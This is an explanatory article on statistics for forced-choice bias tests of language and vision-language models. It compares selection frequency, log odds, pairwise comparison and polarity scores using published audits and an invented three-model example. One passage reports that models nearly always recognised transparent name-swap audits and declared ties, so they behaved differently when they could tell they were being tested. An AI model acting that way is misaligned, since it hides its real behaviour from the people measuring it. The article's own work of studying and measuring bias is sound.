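# Bias metrics for generative models: selection frequency, log odds, pairwise comparison and polarity scores compared

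## Forced-choice tests and the counts behind the statistics

A forced-choice bias test measures whether an AI model favours some groups of people over others. The tester gives the model two or more options that differ in a demographic label (such as two first names, faces or résumés), asks a question that the other information does not settle, and makes the model pick one. A single pick is weak evidence, but over thousands of questions an unbiased model should pick each group about as often as expected by chance. A consistent departure from that rate is a sign of bias.

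The method comes from audits of employers in labour economics, where researchers send out job applications that match in everything except the applicant's apparent race or sex. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, still test language models this way, using pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and different demographics. The method is appealing partly because picks are easy to count, while free text is hard to compare across groups.

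Four common statistics for summarising the counts are selection frequency, log odds, pairwise comparison and the polarity score. The same model may look even-handed by one and lopsided by another. Knowing what goes into the counts helps explain why.

### From a prompt to a table of counts

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two groups of people they would prefer to see saved from death, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The groups differed in one demographic attribute (gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality) and in size, which ranged from one person to ten. For example, a prompt might offer a choice between three men and five women.

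A model may prefer a group because it is larger, so the researchers ran every combination of sizes, with each group appearing equally often at each size. A model that always saves the larger group would then show no overall preference between men and women. The researchers put each comparison to the model eight times, four times in each order, because a model may pick an option for its position in the list or its letter. Bhargava and colleagues found this order effect in all six models they forced to choose between identical candidates.

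Blandfort and colleagues then discarded invalid answers and translated the letters back into groups. That translation is easy to get wrong. If "A" stands for the men in half of the prompts and for the women in the other half, a tally of letters measures the order effect, not gender bias.

The test results reduce to two counts for each identity, meaning the demographic label attached to an option, such as "woman", "Sikh" or "old". An identity's exposure is the number of times the tester offered it as an option, and its picks are the number of times the model chose it. If a model gives 40 usable answers to questions that offer a man and a woman as the options, and chooses the woman in 26, both identities have an exposure of 40, with 26 picks for "woman" and 14 for "man".

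Whether 26 out of 40 is a lot depends on the chance rate, which is how often a model picking at random would select that option. With two options the chance rate is 50%, so 26 out of 40 (65%) is a moderate lean. With five options it is 20%, so 65% would be more than three times chance. In the résumé test in *FAIRE* (2025), models ranked either five résumés, one for each race, or two résumés, one for each gender. The paper compares average ranks, but anyone counting only first places would need a different chance rate for each comparison, because 30% is well above chance for one race among five (20%) and well below chance for one gender out of two (50%).

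Exposure can differ between identities as well. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) had language models choose ten references from a pool of 20, 30 or 48 papers, and varied the number of papers by the minority gender from 2 to 16. Random picking takes half of a pool of 20 but about a fifth of a pool of 48. If 16 of the 48 papers are by women, ten random picks contain 3.3 papers by women on average, so a list with four papers by women and six by men would lean slightly toward women. The study therefore compares selection rates with chance, and on that measure GPT-4o favoured papers by men in every variation.

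### What the model chooses between

Forced-choice tests come in three designs, and the same statistic can mean different things in each.

In one forced-choice test, the model chooses a person for a role. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, started from 186 real job descriptions. For each job, they generated a résumé that met the stated requirements and a reworded copy with the same qualifications. They then gave each version a different demographic signal, either a name or something more explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. Because the two candidates are equally qualified, each group's selection rate should be about 0.5 when the model has to choose. Several models deviated from this rate, and they picked White men least often. GPT-5 stayed close to 0.5. A skew is easiest to interpret in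 this design because the choice resembles one that someone might really delegate to a model.

In another design, the model chooses which of two people fits a description, answering questions such as "Who is friendly?" or "Who is unfriendly?" The description can also be a full sentence. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) wrote 30 sentences with a blank where the name should go, including one about the next director of ten teams and one about a recent fight with a spouse. They offered two first names in random order and asked which fits best, collecting 60,000 answers from each of five models. The picks show an association rather than a decision about who gets or loses a job, and whether a pick is good or bad for the person depends on the description.

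A favourable word and its opposite are usually separate questions in this design, so a model can pick the same person as both the friendly one and the unfriendly one. A model that always picks a particular label when it appears will do this.

The last design reverses the task by showing the model one person and asking it to choose a trait word. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) showed models a single synthetic face or figure and asked which of two descriptions was closer, for 25 pairs such as wealthy and poor, or honest and fraudulent. The prompt told the model to go by visible appearance and, to discourage refusals, added that there was no correct or preferred answer. Each image and word pair was tested with twelve prompts, one for each combination of two word orders, two assignments of the letters (a) and (b), and three random seeds. The score is the share of valid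 answers that chose the favourable word.

When the options are people, picking one means rejecting the others. With two options per question, the overall selection rate is always 50%, because every question adds one pick and two exposures. Such a test can show that a model rates Sikhs as friendlier than Muslims, but not whether it rates both groups as friendly. When the options are words to describe one person, every group can score 90%, or every group 10%, and the tester compares the groups afterwards. Pairwise comparison and other statistics that require opponents cannot be used in this design, because the person has no opponent. Since the person is not an option either, the number of valid answers about that person replaces the number of exposures.

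All three designs can be criticized as artificial. Bhetwal and colleagues call their binary choice contrived and say it mainly tests association, not harm in use. Castleman and colleagues go further, arguing that a valid screener would decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, which a forced choice does not allow. I would not infer much about open conversation from such tests. But Castleman and colleagues also note that many deployed screening systems must produce a ranking, and for those it is useful to know which way a model breaks ties.

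### VIGNETTE

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the study that sets the four statistics side by side. It is a benchmark for vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, and it contains more than 30 million paired images assembled from synthetic pictures of people. The conference version (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

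The researchers began with 167 identities in eight dimensions: ability, age, gender, nationality, physical traits, race and ethnicity, religion, and socioeconomic status. They used an image generator to depict each identity in 75 activities, such as cooking, programming and flying a kite, and in a plain portrait. They then joined pairs of images side by side, with a light blur along the seam. Some pairs show two identities in the same activity, some show one identity in two activities, and some vary both.

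Labels are paired only within a dimension, so an old person can appear beside a teenager but not beside a Buddhist. The number of images per label therefore varies widely. "Man" and "woman" are paired only with each other, which gives 75 images in which both do the same thing. "Doctor" is in a dimension of 54 labels and is paired with the other 53. At 75 images per pair, that gives 3,975 such images of men and another 3,975 of women.

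Raj and colleagues put four kinds of question to these images:

- **Factuality** questions have a right answer. The model must say what each person is doing, or which person is doing a given activity.
- **Perception** questions ask who is better at the activity, who has difficulty with it, who enjoys it and who hates it. Where one person appears in two activities, the model chooses between the activities.
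- **Stereotyping** questions use the plain portraits and ask which person is, for instance, honest or dishonest. There are 30 pairs of opposite words.
- **Decision-making** questions ask whom to select for a role that matches the activity, such as whom to hire as a cook.

In the decision-making test, the model selects a person for a role, and in the stereotyping test, it selects a person for a trait word. The factuality test differs because a high selection frequency there indicates accurate recognition rather than preference.

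Software restricted the models' output to the listed answers, but the paper is unclear about what those answers were. The main text gives two options for perception questions, the two identities, while an appendix adds "both" and "none" for questions that ask which person. With four options, the chance rate is 25% instead of 50%.

The answers also named the identities in words, so a model could be responding to the label rather than the picture. Human annotators found the two identities visually distinguishable in 951 of 1,200 sampled pairs. In the remaining fifth or so, the picture may give a model little information for choosing between them. When Raj and colleagues replaced the labels with "the left person" and "the right person" on a subset of images, many identities kept roughly the same selection frequency, but several shifted a great deal and some reversed. The researchers allow that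 the labels may have driven the original picks for the identities that changed, or that the models may have confused left with right.

The main experiments cover three fairly small open models: DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.6 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Raj and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-VL-30B on 100 paired images of cooking, and found uneven selection there too. A hundred pairs contain 200 people, so if the sample spanned most of the 167 identities, each appeared once or twice. That is too few appearances to rank identities within a model, though the results do suggest that newer models select unevenly. A further check used real photographs of people cooking or programming, with five racial and ethnic groups and both genders.

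From these picks and exposures the researchers computed their four statistics:

- **Selection frequency** is the percentage of an identity's exposures in which the model picked it.
- **Log odds** set an identity's picks against its non-picks on a logarithmic scale with zero at an even split, and VIGNETTE uses the difference between two of them to compare one activity with all the others.
- **PairComp**, the benchmark's pairwise comparison, is an identity's selection frequency against one opponent minus its selection frequency against all others.
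- **The polarity score** is an identity's selection frequency for a favourable word minus its selection frequency for the unfavourable opposite.

### Three invented models

With 167 identities and 75 activities, it is hard to see what any one statistic does to the data. The smaller example below can be checked entirely by hand. Its three models and all their counts are invented.

A forced-choice test compares three identities, A, B and C, in pairs. The letters label the identities, not the positions of the options in the prompt. Four questions ask which of the two to choose as a chef, which to choose as a programmer, which is friendly and which is unfriendly. Each pair appears 100 times per question, and the model always picks one of the two, so the chance rate is 50%. Each identity has two opponents, so its exposure is 200 per question and 800 over all four.

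Model 1 favors A on every question. It picks A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons and A over C in 80 of 100, and it picks B and C equally often when they are compared with each other.

Model 2 gives the same answers as Model 1 for "chef" and "friendly". For "programmer" and "unfriendly", A loses 20–80 to both B and C, while B and C still split evenly.

Model 3's choices form a cycle. On every question, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 80 to 20.

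| Model | Questions | A–B | A–C | B–C | Picks of A (of 200) | Picks of B (of 200) | Picks of C (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Chef, programmer, friendly, unfriendly | 80–20 | 80–20 | 50–50 | 160 | 70 | 70 |
| Model 2 | Chef, friendly | 80–20 | 80–20 | 50–50 | 160 | 70 | 70 |
| Model 2 | Programmer, unfriendly | 20–80 | 20–80 | 50–50 | 40 | 130 | 130 |
| Model 3 | Chef, programmer, friendly, unfriendly | 80–20 | 20–80 | 80–20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

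Each row's counts apply to every question listed in that row. In the pair columns, the first number is for the identity named first, so C's 80–20 win over A in Model 3 appears under A–C as 20–80.

Model 1 picks A 160 times as the friendly one and 160 times as the unfriendly one, so its tendency to pick A does not show a positive bias toward A. Model 2 picks A 160, 40, 160 and 40 times on the four questions, for a total of 400 out of 800. It also picks B and C 400 times each. Model 3 picks every identity 400 times, even though none of its pairings is close to an even split.

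## Selection frequency

Raj and colleagues work out an identity's selection frequency for each activity separately and then take the mean. If an identity appears in m activities, with p picks out of n exposures in each, the result is

S = 100 × (p₁/n₁ + p₂/n₂ + … + pₘ/nₘ) ÷ m

S runs from 0 to 100. A high value is favourable when the question is whom to hire, and unfavourable when the question is who is struggling with the task.

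### Averaging over activities or pooling the counts

Suppose a model picks an identity in 9 of 10 comparisons about cooking and in 100 of 1,000 about programming. The two rates are 90% and 10%, so VIGNETTE's formula gives 50%. Pooling all the counts gives 109 picks out of 1,010 comparisons, or 10.8%.

Both figures are valid, but the mean over activities describes how the model treats the identity in a typical activity, while the pooled figure describes how it does so in a typical answer. Pooling makes sense if the number of questions about each activity reflects how often the activity comes up in real use. In most benchmarks that number only reflects how many images or prompts someone produced, which is a reason to prefer the mean. The drawback of the mean is that ten answers about cooking count as much as a thousand about programming, so chance variation in the ten can change S substantially.

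The two methods give the same result when exposures are equal, as in VIGNETTE's full set of same-activity pairs, where each identity appears equally often in all 75 activities. The choice matters when a tester uses a random subset of the images or discards invalid answers that are more common for some activities than for others.

### What a value of 50 can hide

In the running example, Model 1 picks A in 160 of 200 exposures on every question, so A's selection frequency is 80. For Model 2 the four questions give 80, 20, 80 and 20, with a mean of 50. For Model 3 each question gives 50, and so does the mean. Splitting the same answers by question and by opponent shows what is behind these values:

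| S for identity A | All answers | Chef, friendly | Programmer, unfriendly | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

Models 2 and 3 have the same overall figure as a model that tosses a coin. Model 2 has two strong leans in opposite directions, which cancel across questions. A breakdown by question reveals them, but a breakdown by opponent does not. Model 3's leans cancel within every question, so S is 50 for each one, but a breakdown by opponent reveals them.

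VIGNETTE does not average "friendly" with "unfriendly", which would be odd, but its formula does average over activities. Model 2's answers for "chef" and "programmer" also average to 50. A model that always chose women as chefs and men as programmers could score 50 for both genders on those two activities.

### One identity's gain is another's loss

In Model 1, B and C each have a selection frequency of 35, the mean of 20 against A and 50 against each other. These low frequencies result from the model's preference for A, though they could be mistaken for a bias against both B and C.

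The three values add up to 150 because the overall selection rate is fixed at 50%. If A gained ten points, B and C would lose ten between them. S therefore cannot be used to tell a model that favours A from one that disfavours both B and C.

With only two groups, the second percentage adds no information. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for outcomes such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant. They picked the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions, so they picked the man in the other 43.6%. When the outcome was bad for the person chosen, such as a layoff or an eviction, they picked the woman 48.7% of the time.

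The fixed total also helps check published figures. Raj and colleagues ran a smaller test with real photographs, repeated it on matching synthetic images, and reported S for each of the ten groups. For Llama 3.2 on the synthetic images of programming, the ten values average exactly 50%, as they should if the model chose one person from every pair. The average is about 30% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. If all ten groups had equal exposure, GPT-5.2 picked one of the two people in about 59% of pairs, and Gemini in only 28%. The "both" and "none" options mentioned in the paper's appendix probably explain these lower averages.

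Gemini picked East Asian women as programmers in 29% of their exposures. This is twice the model's average and the highest of the ten values, although it looks like rejection when compared only with the chance rate of 50%.

The same arithmetic weakens one of VIGNETTE's comparisons between models. Raj and colleagues averaged the decision-making scores over all the identities in each dimension. The averages for the three main models were roughly 40% to 50%, and the researchers described the scores as relatively stable across models. An average over a whole comparison set must be close to the chance rate whatever the model prefers, so even two models with opposite biases would have similar averages. The researchers normalised the scores where necessary, so the constraint may not hold exactly, but the similarity is still poor evidence that the models share a bias. Their breakdown by identity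 shows that the models often differ.

### Whom the models picked in VIGNETTE

The results for single identities are more informative. When asked whom to select for a role, the three open models taken together picked handsome and attractive people more often than fat, disfigured and ugly people. They also picked Indonesian and Asian people more often than Caucasian, Brazilian and Egyptian people. Among the socioeconomic labels, they picked "urban" very often, and pastors and plumbers least often.

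Some of these results conflict with the same models' answers to other questions. Black, Moroccan and Nepali people fared badly on the stereotyping questions, yet the models often picked them for roles. The models rated handsome and attractive people low on competence but still preferred to hire them. The models treated German and Greek people as capable but seldom chose them. College students and adolescents also did better on perception than on selection.

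Raj and colleagues conclude that bias on one kind of question does not carry over to another in any fixed way, so nobody can predict a model's decisions from its stereotypes alone. This conclusion seems right, though limited, and it is a practical reason not to use trait questions as an easier substitute for decision questions.

I would put less weight on any particular group's rank. The paper lists Sikhs among the religious groups that models select more often in one passage, and among those rarely chosen in another. S also depends on which other groups are in the comparison set. In the smaller test with ten groups, Llama 3.2 picked Black women in 4% of programming pairs and Black men in 8%, compared with 77% for Indian women and 81% for Indian men. These figures may be consistent with the finding that models often select Black people, because that finding combines three models and compares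 "Black" with 13 other labels.

### Randomising the other attributes

Selection frequency measures how often a model picks an option, but not why. In VIGNETTE, the image generator produced each person's clothes, posture and surroundings along with their identity. Raj and colleagues let these details vary because they thought tight control would make the pictures less realistic. If a model often picks the picture of a Nepali cook, it could be responding to the kitchen rather than to the cook's identity.

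Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call attributes bundled in this way "aliased". Their example is an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Any of the three could have affected the responses, as could the education or religion that people associate with those traits.

Their solution is to vary many attributes at once, independently and at random. It builds on conjoint analysis, used in marketing research since the 1970s, in which people choose between profiles that combine several attributes. If a computer draws each attribute separately, a woman's profile is no more likely than a man's to include a good degree or a long career. Differences in education and experience then even out over many choices.

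The quantity they estimate is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in a profile's probability of being picked when one attribute changes and the rest of the profile stays the same. For gender, the definition works like this:

1. Take one profile and one set of opponents. Find the probability that the profile wins if it belongs to a woman, and subtract the probability that it wins if it belongs to a man.
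2. Do the same for every other combination of attributes and opponents.
3. Average the differences, giving each combination the weight it has in the design.

When the attributes vary independently, researchers can calculate the AMCE without running all of these comparisons, because it equals the selection frequency of women's profiles minus that of men's profiles. Survey researchers call these selection frequencies marginal means. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 14,239 people chose between proposals for regulating AI, reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in a supplement.

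*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists the assumptions the method needs. One is that earlier questions do not affect later answers, which is easier to guarantee with a language model than with a person because the tester can start a new conversation for every question. Another is that the order of the profiles does not matter. This is often false for language models, but random ordering at least keeps the order effect from favouring one group.

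An AMCE depends on the mix of opponents, so it can differ from the result of a head-to-head contest, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model picks the woman in 60% of pairs that contain one woman and one man, and has no other preference. If every pair is mixed, women's selection frequency is 60% and men's is 40%, a gap of 20 points. If the computer draws each profile's gender at random, half of the pairs contain two women or two men. A woman then wins 60% of the time against a man and 50% against another woman, or 55% overall. Men win 45% overall, so the same model has an AMCE of 10 points.

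### The physician-choice audit

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) used this design to test language models. They wrote profile cards for fictional family doctors and asked each model to recommend one of five to a patient who was new in town, managing a chronic condition, or uninsured and paying out of pocket.

Eight attributes varied at random from card to card: patient rating, number of reviews, age of the latest review, whether the practice responds to feedback, hospital affiliation, fee, telehealth and years in practice. The card's position in the list also varied, as did the doctor's name, which signalled a gender and one of five ethnic groups. Each of the seven models received the same 3,024 sets of cards. This test and eight variations on it, such as a different card layout, produced 40,068 usable responses.

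Ratings and fees had the largest effects on which doctor was recommended, compared with a 20% chance of recommendation under random choice. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the probability of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20.0 points. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), a companion audit with twelve models and five hotels per question, reports almost the same effect for a top guest rating, 31.6 points.

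The effects of names were much smaller. Before analysing the main data, Gillani and Baig set equivalence bounds at 1.5 points on either side of zero and decided to treat any demographic effect within them as too small to matter. Without these bounds, a result that is not statistically significant could mean that the model treats two groups alike, or only that the test was too small to find a difference. If the whole confidence interval falls inside the bounds, the data support parity.

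| Name signal | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Position relative to the ±1.5-point bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, compared with male | +2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 | Entirely above |
| South Asian, compared with White | +2.9 | 1.7 to 4.0 | Entirely above |
| Hispanic, compared with White | +2.8 | 1.7 to 3.9 | Entirely above |
| Black, compared with White | +1.3 | 0.3 to 2.4 | Crosses the upper bound |
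| East Asian, compared with White | +0.3 | −0.8 to 1.3 | Inside |

The models therefore favoured women by more than the margin the researchers had agreed to ignore. The effect was 2.5 points, with the models picking about 21% of the women's cards and 19% of the men's. For comparison, moving a card from first to last place lowered its selection rate by 6.2 points. The estimated effect for Black-signalled names is positive, but the true effect could be above or below the margin.

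The effects of gender and ethnicity are roughly additive. Cards with Hispanic women's names gained 5.7 points over cards with White men's names, and none of the nine other combinations of gender and ethnicity passed the test for parity with White men. Gender appeared in at most 0.03% of the models' stated reasons, and ethnicity appeared just as rarely, so the explanations would not have revealed these effects.

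However, one of the audit's own checks failed. Gillani and Baig used several names for each combination of gender and ethnicity. If the models responded only to gender and ethnicity, they should have picked the names within each combination about equally often. The selection frequencies differed by far more than chance would explain (a likelihood ratio of 370 on 30 degrees of freedom), so something else about the individual names also affected the models' choices, perhaps how familiar they were.

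This makes the ethnicity results less certain than their intervals suggest. The intervals account for random variation between sets of cards, but not for the choice of names. Each combination had only four first names, and another list of Hispanic names might have produced an effect of one point or five. The gender result is probably more reliable, because it compares 20 women's first names with 20 men's across all five ethnic groups. Gillani and Baig advise against reading the estimates as precise effects of a demographic category.

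The choice of models is also a limitation. Six of the seven models in the main panel were small open-weight models and the seventh was GPT-4o mini. Their preference for women ranged from almost none to clearly positive. The researchers also tried 50 sets of cards on four newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. All four picked women more often than men. They also picked East Asian doctors in 31% to 36% of exposures and White doctors in 12% to 19%, a gap that did not appear in the main panel. Fifty sets are too few to establish a new pattern, but they are a good reason not to assume that the main panel's ethnicity results apply to current models.

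### What randomisation adds to a raw percentage

Gillani and Baig used randomisation to separate the effect of a doctor's name from the effects of ratings, fees and experience. They could not have done this by asking the models to recommend real doctors and counting the women, because these attributes are correlated in real directories. Randomisation also puts every effect on one scale, which shows that the preference for women is real but about a twelfth as large as the effect of a much better rating.

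Raw selection frequency can also isolate the effect of a demographic label in designs simpler than a full conjoint experiment. Castleman and colleagues gave both candidates the same qualifications. Rozado let the candidates differ but asked every question twice, swapping the gender labels the second time.

But a test in which only the name differs is easy for a model to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models nearly always recognised a transparent audit. When they compared otherwise identical applications, they declared a tie every time, whether the varying detail was race or a hobby. Varying the fee and the rating gives a model ordinary reasons to choose and makes the purpose of the test less obvious.

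One weakness of the AMCE is that it depends on the other attributes in the design. If all the doctors had charged the same fee and had the same rating, their names would probably have decided more of the choices, and the effects of gender and ethnicity would have been larger. Ganter (2021) argues in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* that the AMCE is not a measure of preference, because it mixes preferences with the make-up of the profiles. This is tolerable in an audit, and even useful if the profiles resemble those the system will process in practice. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest weighting the combinations of attributes by how common they are in the real world, which would bring the estimate closer to what users see.

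Comparing AMCEs between models is riskier, because each one is a difference from a baseline group. Suppose three ethnic groups appear equally often in a five-option test. One model picks White, Black and Hispanic candidates 20% of the time each, and another picks them 14%, 20% and 26% of the time. Both models pick Black candidates at the chance rate of 20%, but their AMCEs for Black candidates differ. The first model's is zero with either of the other groups as the baseline, while the second's is +6 points with White candidates as the baseline and −6 with Hispanic candidates.

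Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published comparisons between groups of survey respondents, where the choice of baseline could change the size, sign and statistical significance of a difference. They recommend comparing marginal means instead. The equivalent for a bias test is to randomise the attributes and report each group's plain selection frequency next to the chance rate.

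## Log odds

Selection frequency compares an identity's picks with its exposures. Odds compare the picks with the non-picks, and log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With p picks out of n exposures,

log odds = ln(p ÷ (n − p))

Model 1 picks A as a chef in 160 of 200 exposures, so A's odds are 160 to 40, or 4, and the log odds are 1.39. With only 40 picks, the odds would be 0.25 and the log odds −1.39, so the log odds for rates of 80% and 20% are equally far from zero. The scale stretches near 0% and 100%. A rate of 95% has log odds of 2.94, 99% has 4.60, and 100% has infinite log odds.

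Log odds of zero mean that the model selects a group half the time, which matches the chance rate only when the model has two options. In Gillani and Baig's audit, each model recommended one doctor out of five, so random picking would give every group log odds of −1.39.

Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, works on this scale, as does the Bradley–Terry model of paired contests. In papers on bias, however, "log odds" and "log-odds ratio" can refer to any of four quantities:

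| What it compares | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing options | ln(picks of one ÷ picks of the other) | Which option does the model prefer when it must choose between them? |
| Two possible answers to one prompt | ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no") | How strongly does the model lean in this answer? |
| Two groups | ln(odds for one group ÷ odds for the other) | Do the two groups have different odds of being picked? |
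| One activity and all others, for the same identity | ln(odds in the activity ÷ odds elsewhere) | Does the model pick this identity more for this activity than for others? |

### Two competing options

When a model must pick one of two options, the odds of it picking the first are the number of times it picked the first divided by the number of times it picked the second.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used this version to test reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce the ones people prefer. One of their tests has 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For one reward model, they report log odds of −1.012 for the female version over the male. That corresponds to 64 pairs in which the female version scored higher and 176 in which the male version scored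 higher or tied (ln(64 ÷ 176) = −1.012).

The paper calls this figure a log-odds ratio, but the figure uses only one set of odds. A true log-odds ratio would be the female version's log odds minus the male version's (+1.012), which gives −2.02. One paper could therefore report −1.01 and another −2.02 for the same results.

Counting wins also lets researchers compare reward models that score on different scales. The average absolute gap in score between the male and female versions of an occupation was 0.002 points for one model and 27 for another, mostly because their scales differ. However, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

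If one option wins every time, its log odds are infinite. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid this by replacing a rate of 100% with a value just below it. The result then depends only on that value. A value of 99.9% gives log odds of 6.9 and 99.9999% gives 13.8, whether the test had 20 pairs or 2,000.

### Two possible answers to one prompt

A language model gives a score called a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" equals the log odds of "yes" over "no". A tester who can see the logits gets a graded measurement from a single answer, without counting how often the model picks each word.

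Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used the logit difference to measure how race and gender affect decisions. They took 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, where "yes" was always the favourable answer. Each question had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blinded version that left out both attributes and called the person "they". The researchers then measured how far the demographic details moved the logit difference from its blinded value.

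The mean absolute shift was 1.34 logits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by 3.8, and a shift of 3.85 by 47. From an even split, a shift towards "yes" would raise its probability to 79% in the first case and 98% in the second. But a large shift in logits does not always change a decision. If the blinded probability of "yes" were 99.99%, a shift of 3.85 logits towards "no" would still leave it at 99.5%.

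The mean absolute shift also ignores direction, so it measures how much demographic details change the answers, but not whether they favour one group over another. Christian and Mazor tested for that with a separate regression and found that both models answered more favourably for some groups. When the researchers told the models not to discriminate, the differences between groups shrank somewhat, but the mean absolute shift grew to 2.48 for Qwen and 4.85 for GPT-4.1. For Qwen, the instruction made "yes" more likely on average across the groups.

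Logits are harder to obtain from commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. When "yes" or "no" was not among them, the researchers used the probability of the 20th token, which is at least as high as the missing one. The values for GPT-4.1 also varied between identical calls, so the researchers averaged them over 50 calls.

Log odds computed from logits are not comparable with log odds computed from counts. Suppose a model gives the man a logit 0.1 higher than the alternative in each of 100 pairs. If the tester always takes the likelier answer, the model picks the man 100 times and the log odds from the counts are infinite. If the tester samples answers according to their probabilities, the model picks him about 52 times.

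Log probabilities can be a good guide to the answers a model gives when sampled. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a check in which OLMo-7B was asked each of a set of opinion questions 100 times. The answers closely matched the distribution implied by the log probabilities, with an average distance of 0.034 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. This check covered only one model and one kind of question, and other studies have found that first-token probabilities can point to a different answer from the one the model writes.

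Probabilities can also reveal bias that does not show in a model's picks. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. A commercial model called Jev chose "unknown" or an equivalent for 99.5% of the questions that the text did not settle, so its picks show almost no bias. But on a question about whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, Jev gave a probability of 0.64 to the neutral answer, 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. Across all eleven categories of the benchmark, a bias score based on Jev's probabilities was higher than one based on its picks.

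Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, however, so the log odds of the judge over the cook could be anything above about 4.3.

### Two groups

A log-odds ratio in the strict sense compares two sets of odds:

log-odds ratio = ln(p₁ ÷ (n₁ − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (n₂ − p₂))

*Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) gives a medical example. If 60% of people with a certain risk factor develop depression and 30% of people without it do, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43. The odds ratio is therefore 3.5, although 60% is only twice 30%. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is 1.25.

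This formula suits tests that show the model one person at a time and ask it to choose a trait word, because each group's rate can then vary independently. If a model calls 90% of one group honest and 80% of another, the log-odds ratio is ln 9 − ln 4, or 0.81.

Log odds suit head-to-head choices less well, because each time one group is picked, the other is not. A significance test that treats the two groups as independent samples therefore counts every choice twice and overstates the evidence.

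The same formula works for words. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) compares the vocabulary three language models used in persuasive messages about climate and energy aimed at men with that in messages aimed at women. Islam's version of the formula adds 1 to every count. In the paper's example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. Islam reports an odds ratio of 2.47, but the formula gives 2.93. Without adding 1 to each count, the ratio would be 3.11.

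For age, Islam compares each of four groups with the other three pooled. The same method can be applied to forced choices by comparing one identity with all the others on the same question. When choosing a chef, Model 1 picks A 160 times and rejects A 40 times, while it picks B or C 140 times and rejects them 260 times. The log-odds ratio is ln(160 ÷ 40) − ln(140 ÷ 260), or 2.01, which shows the model's preference for A.

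### One activity and all others

VIGNETTE keeps the identity fixed and compares activities. Let p and n be an identity's picks and exposures in one activity, and P and N its total picks and exposures in all the others. Raj and colleagues calculate

log-odds ratio = ln((p + 1) ÷ (n − p + 1)) − ln((P + 1) ÷ (N − P + 1))

In the paper, a positive value means disproportionate selection in that activity, a negative value means under-selection, and zero "indicates no bias".

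The running example has only two activities, so "programmer" serves as "all others" for "chef". The scores for A as a chef are:

- **Model 1:** ln(161 ÷ 41) − ln(161 ÷ 41) = 0
- **Model 2:** ln(161 ÷ 41) − ln(41 ÷ 161) = 2.74
- **Model 3:** ln(101 ÷ 101) − ln(101 ÷ 101) = 0

Model 1 scores zero because it picks A in the same 80% of exposures for both roles. The statistic measures specialisation, meaning whether the model picks an identity more for some activities than for others, not how often it picks that identity overall. An identity picked 99% of the time in every activity also scores zero, as does one picked 1% of the time in every activity.

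The versions of log odds that use counts disagree about A as a chef:

| Log odds for A as a chef | A over B | A compared with B and C pooled | Chef compared with programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.39 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1.39 | 2.01 | 2.74 |
| Model 3 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 select A as chef equally often and differ only in how often they select A as programmer. Averaging A's selection frequency over the two roles would hide Model 2's bias, because its opposite leans cancel. A tester who wants to know whether a model favors certain groups for certain jobs therefore has good reason to use VIGNETTE's version.

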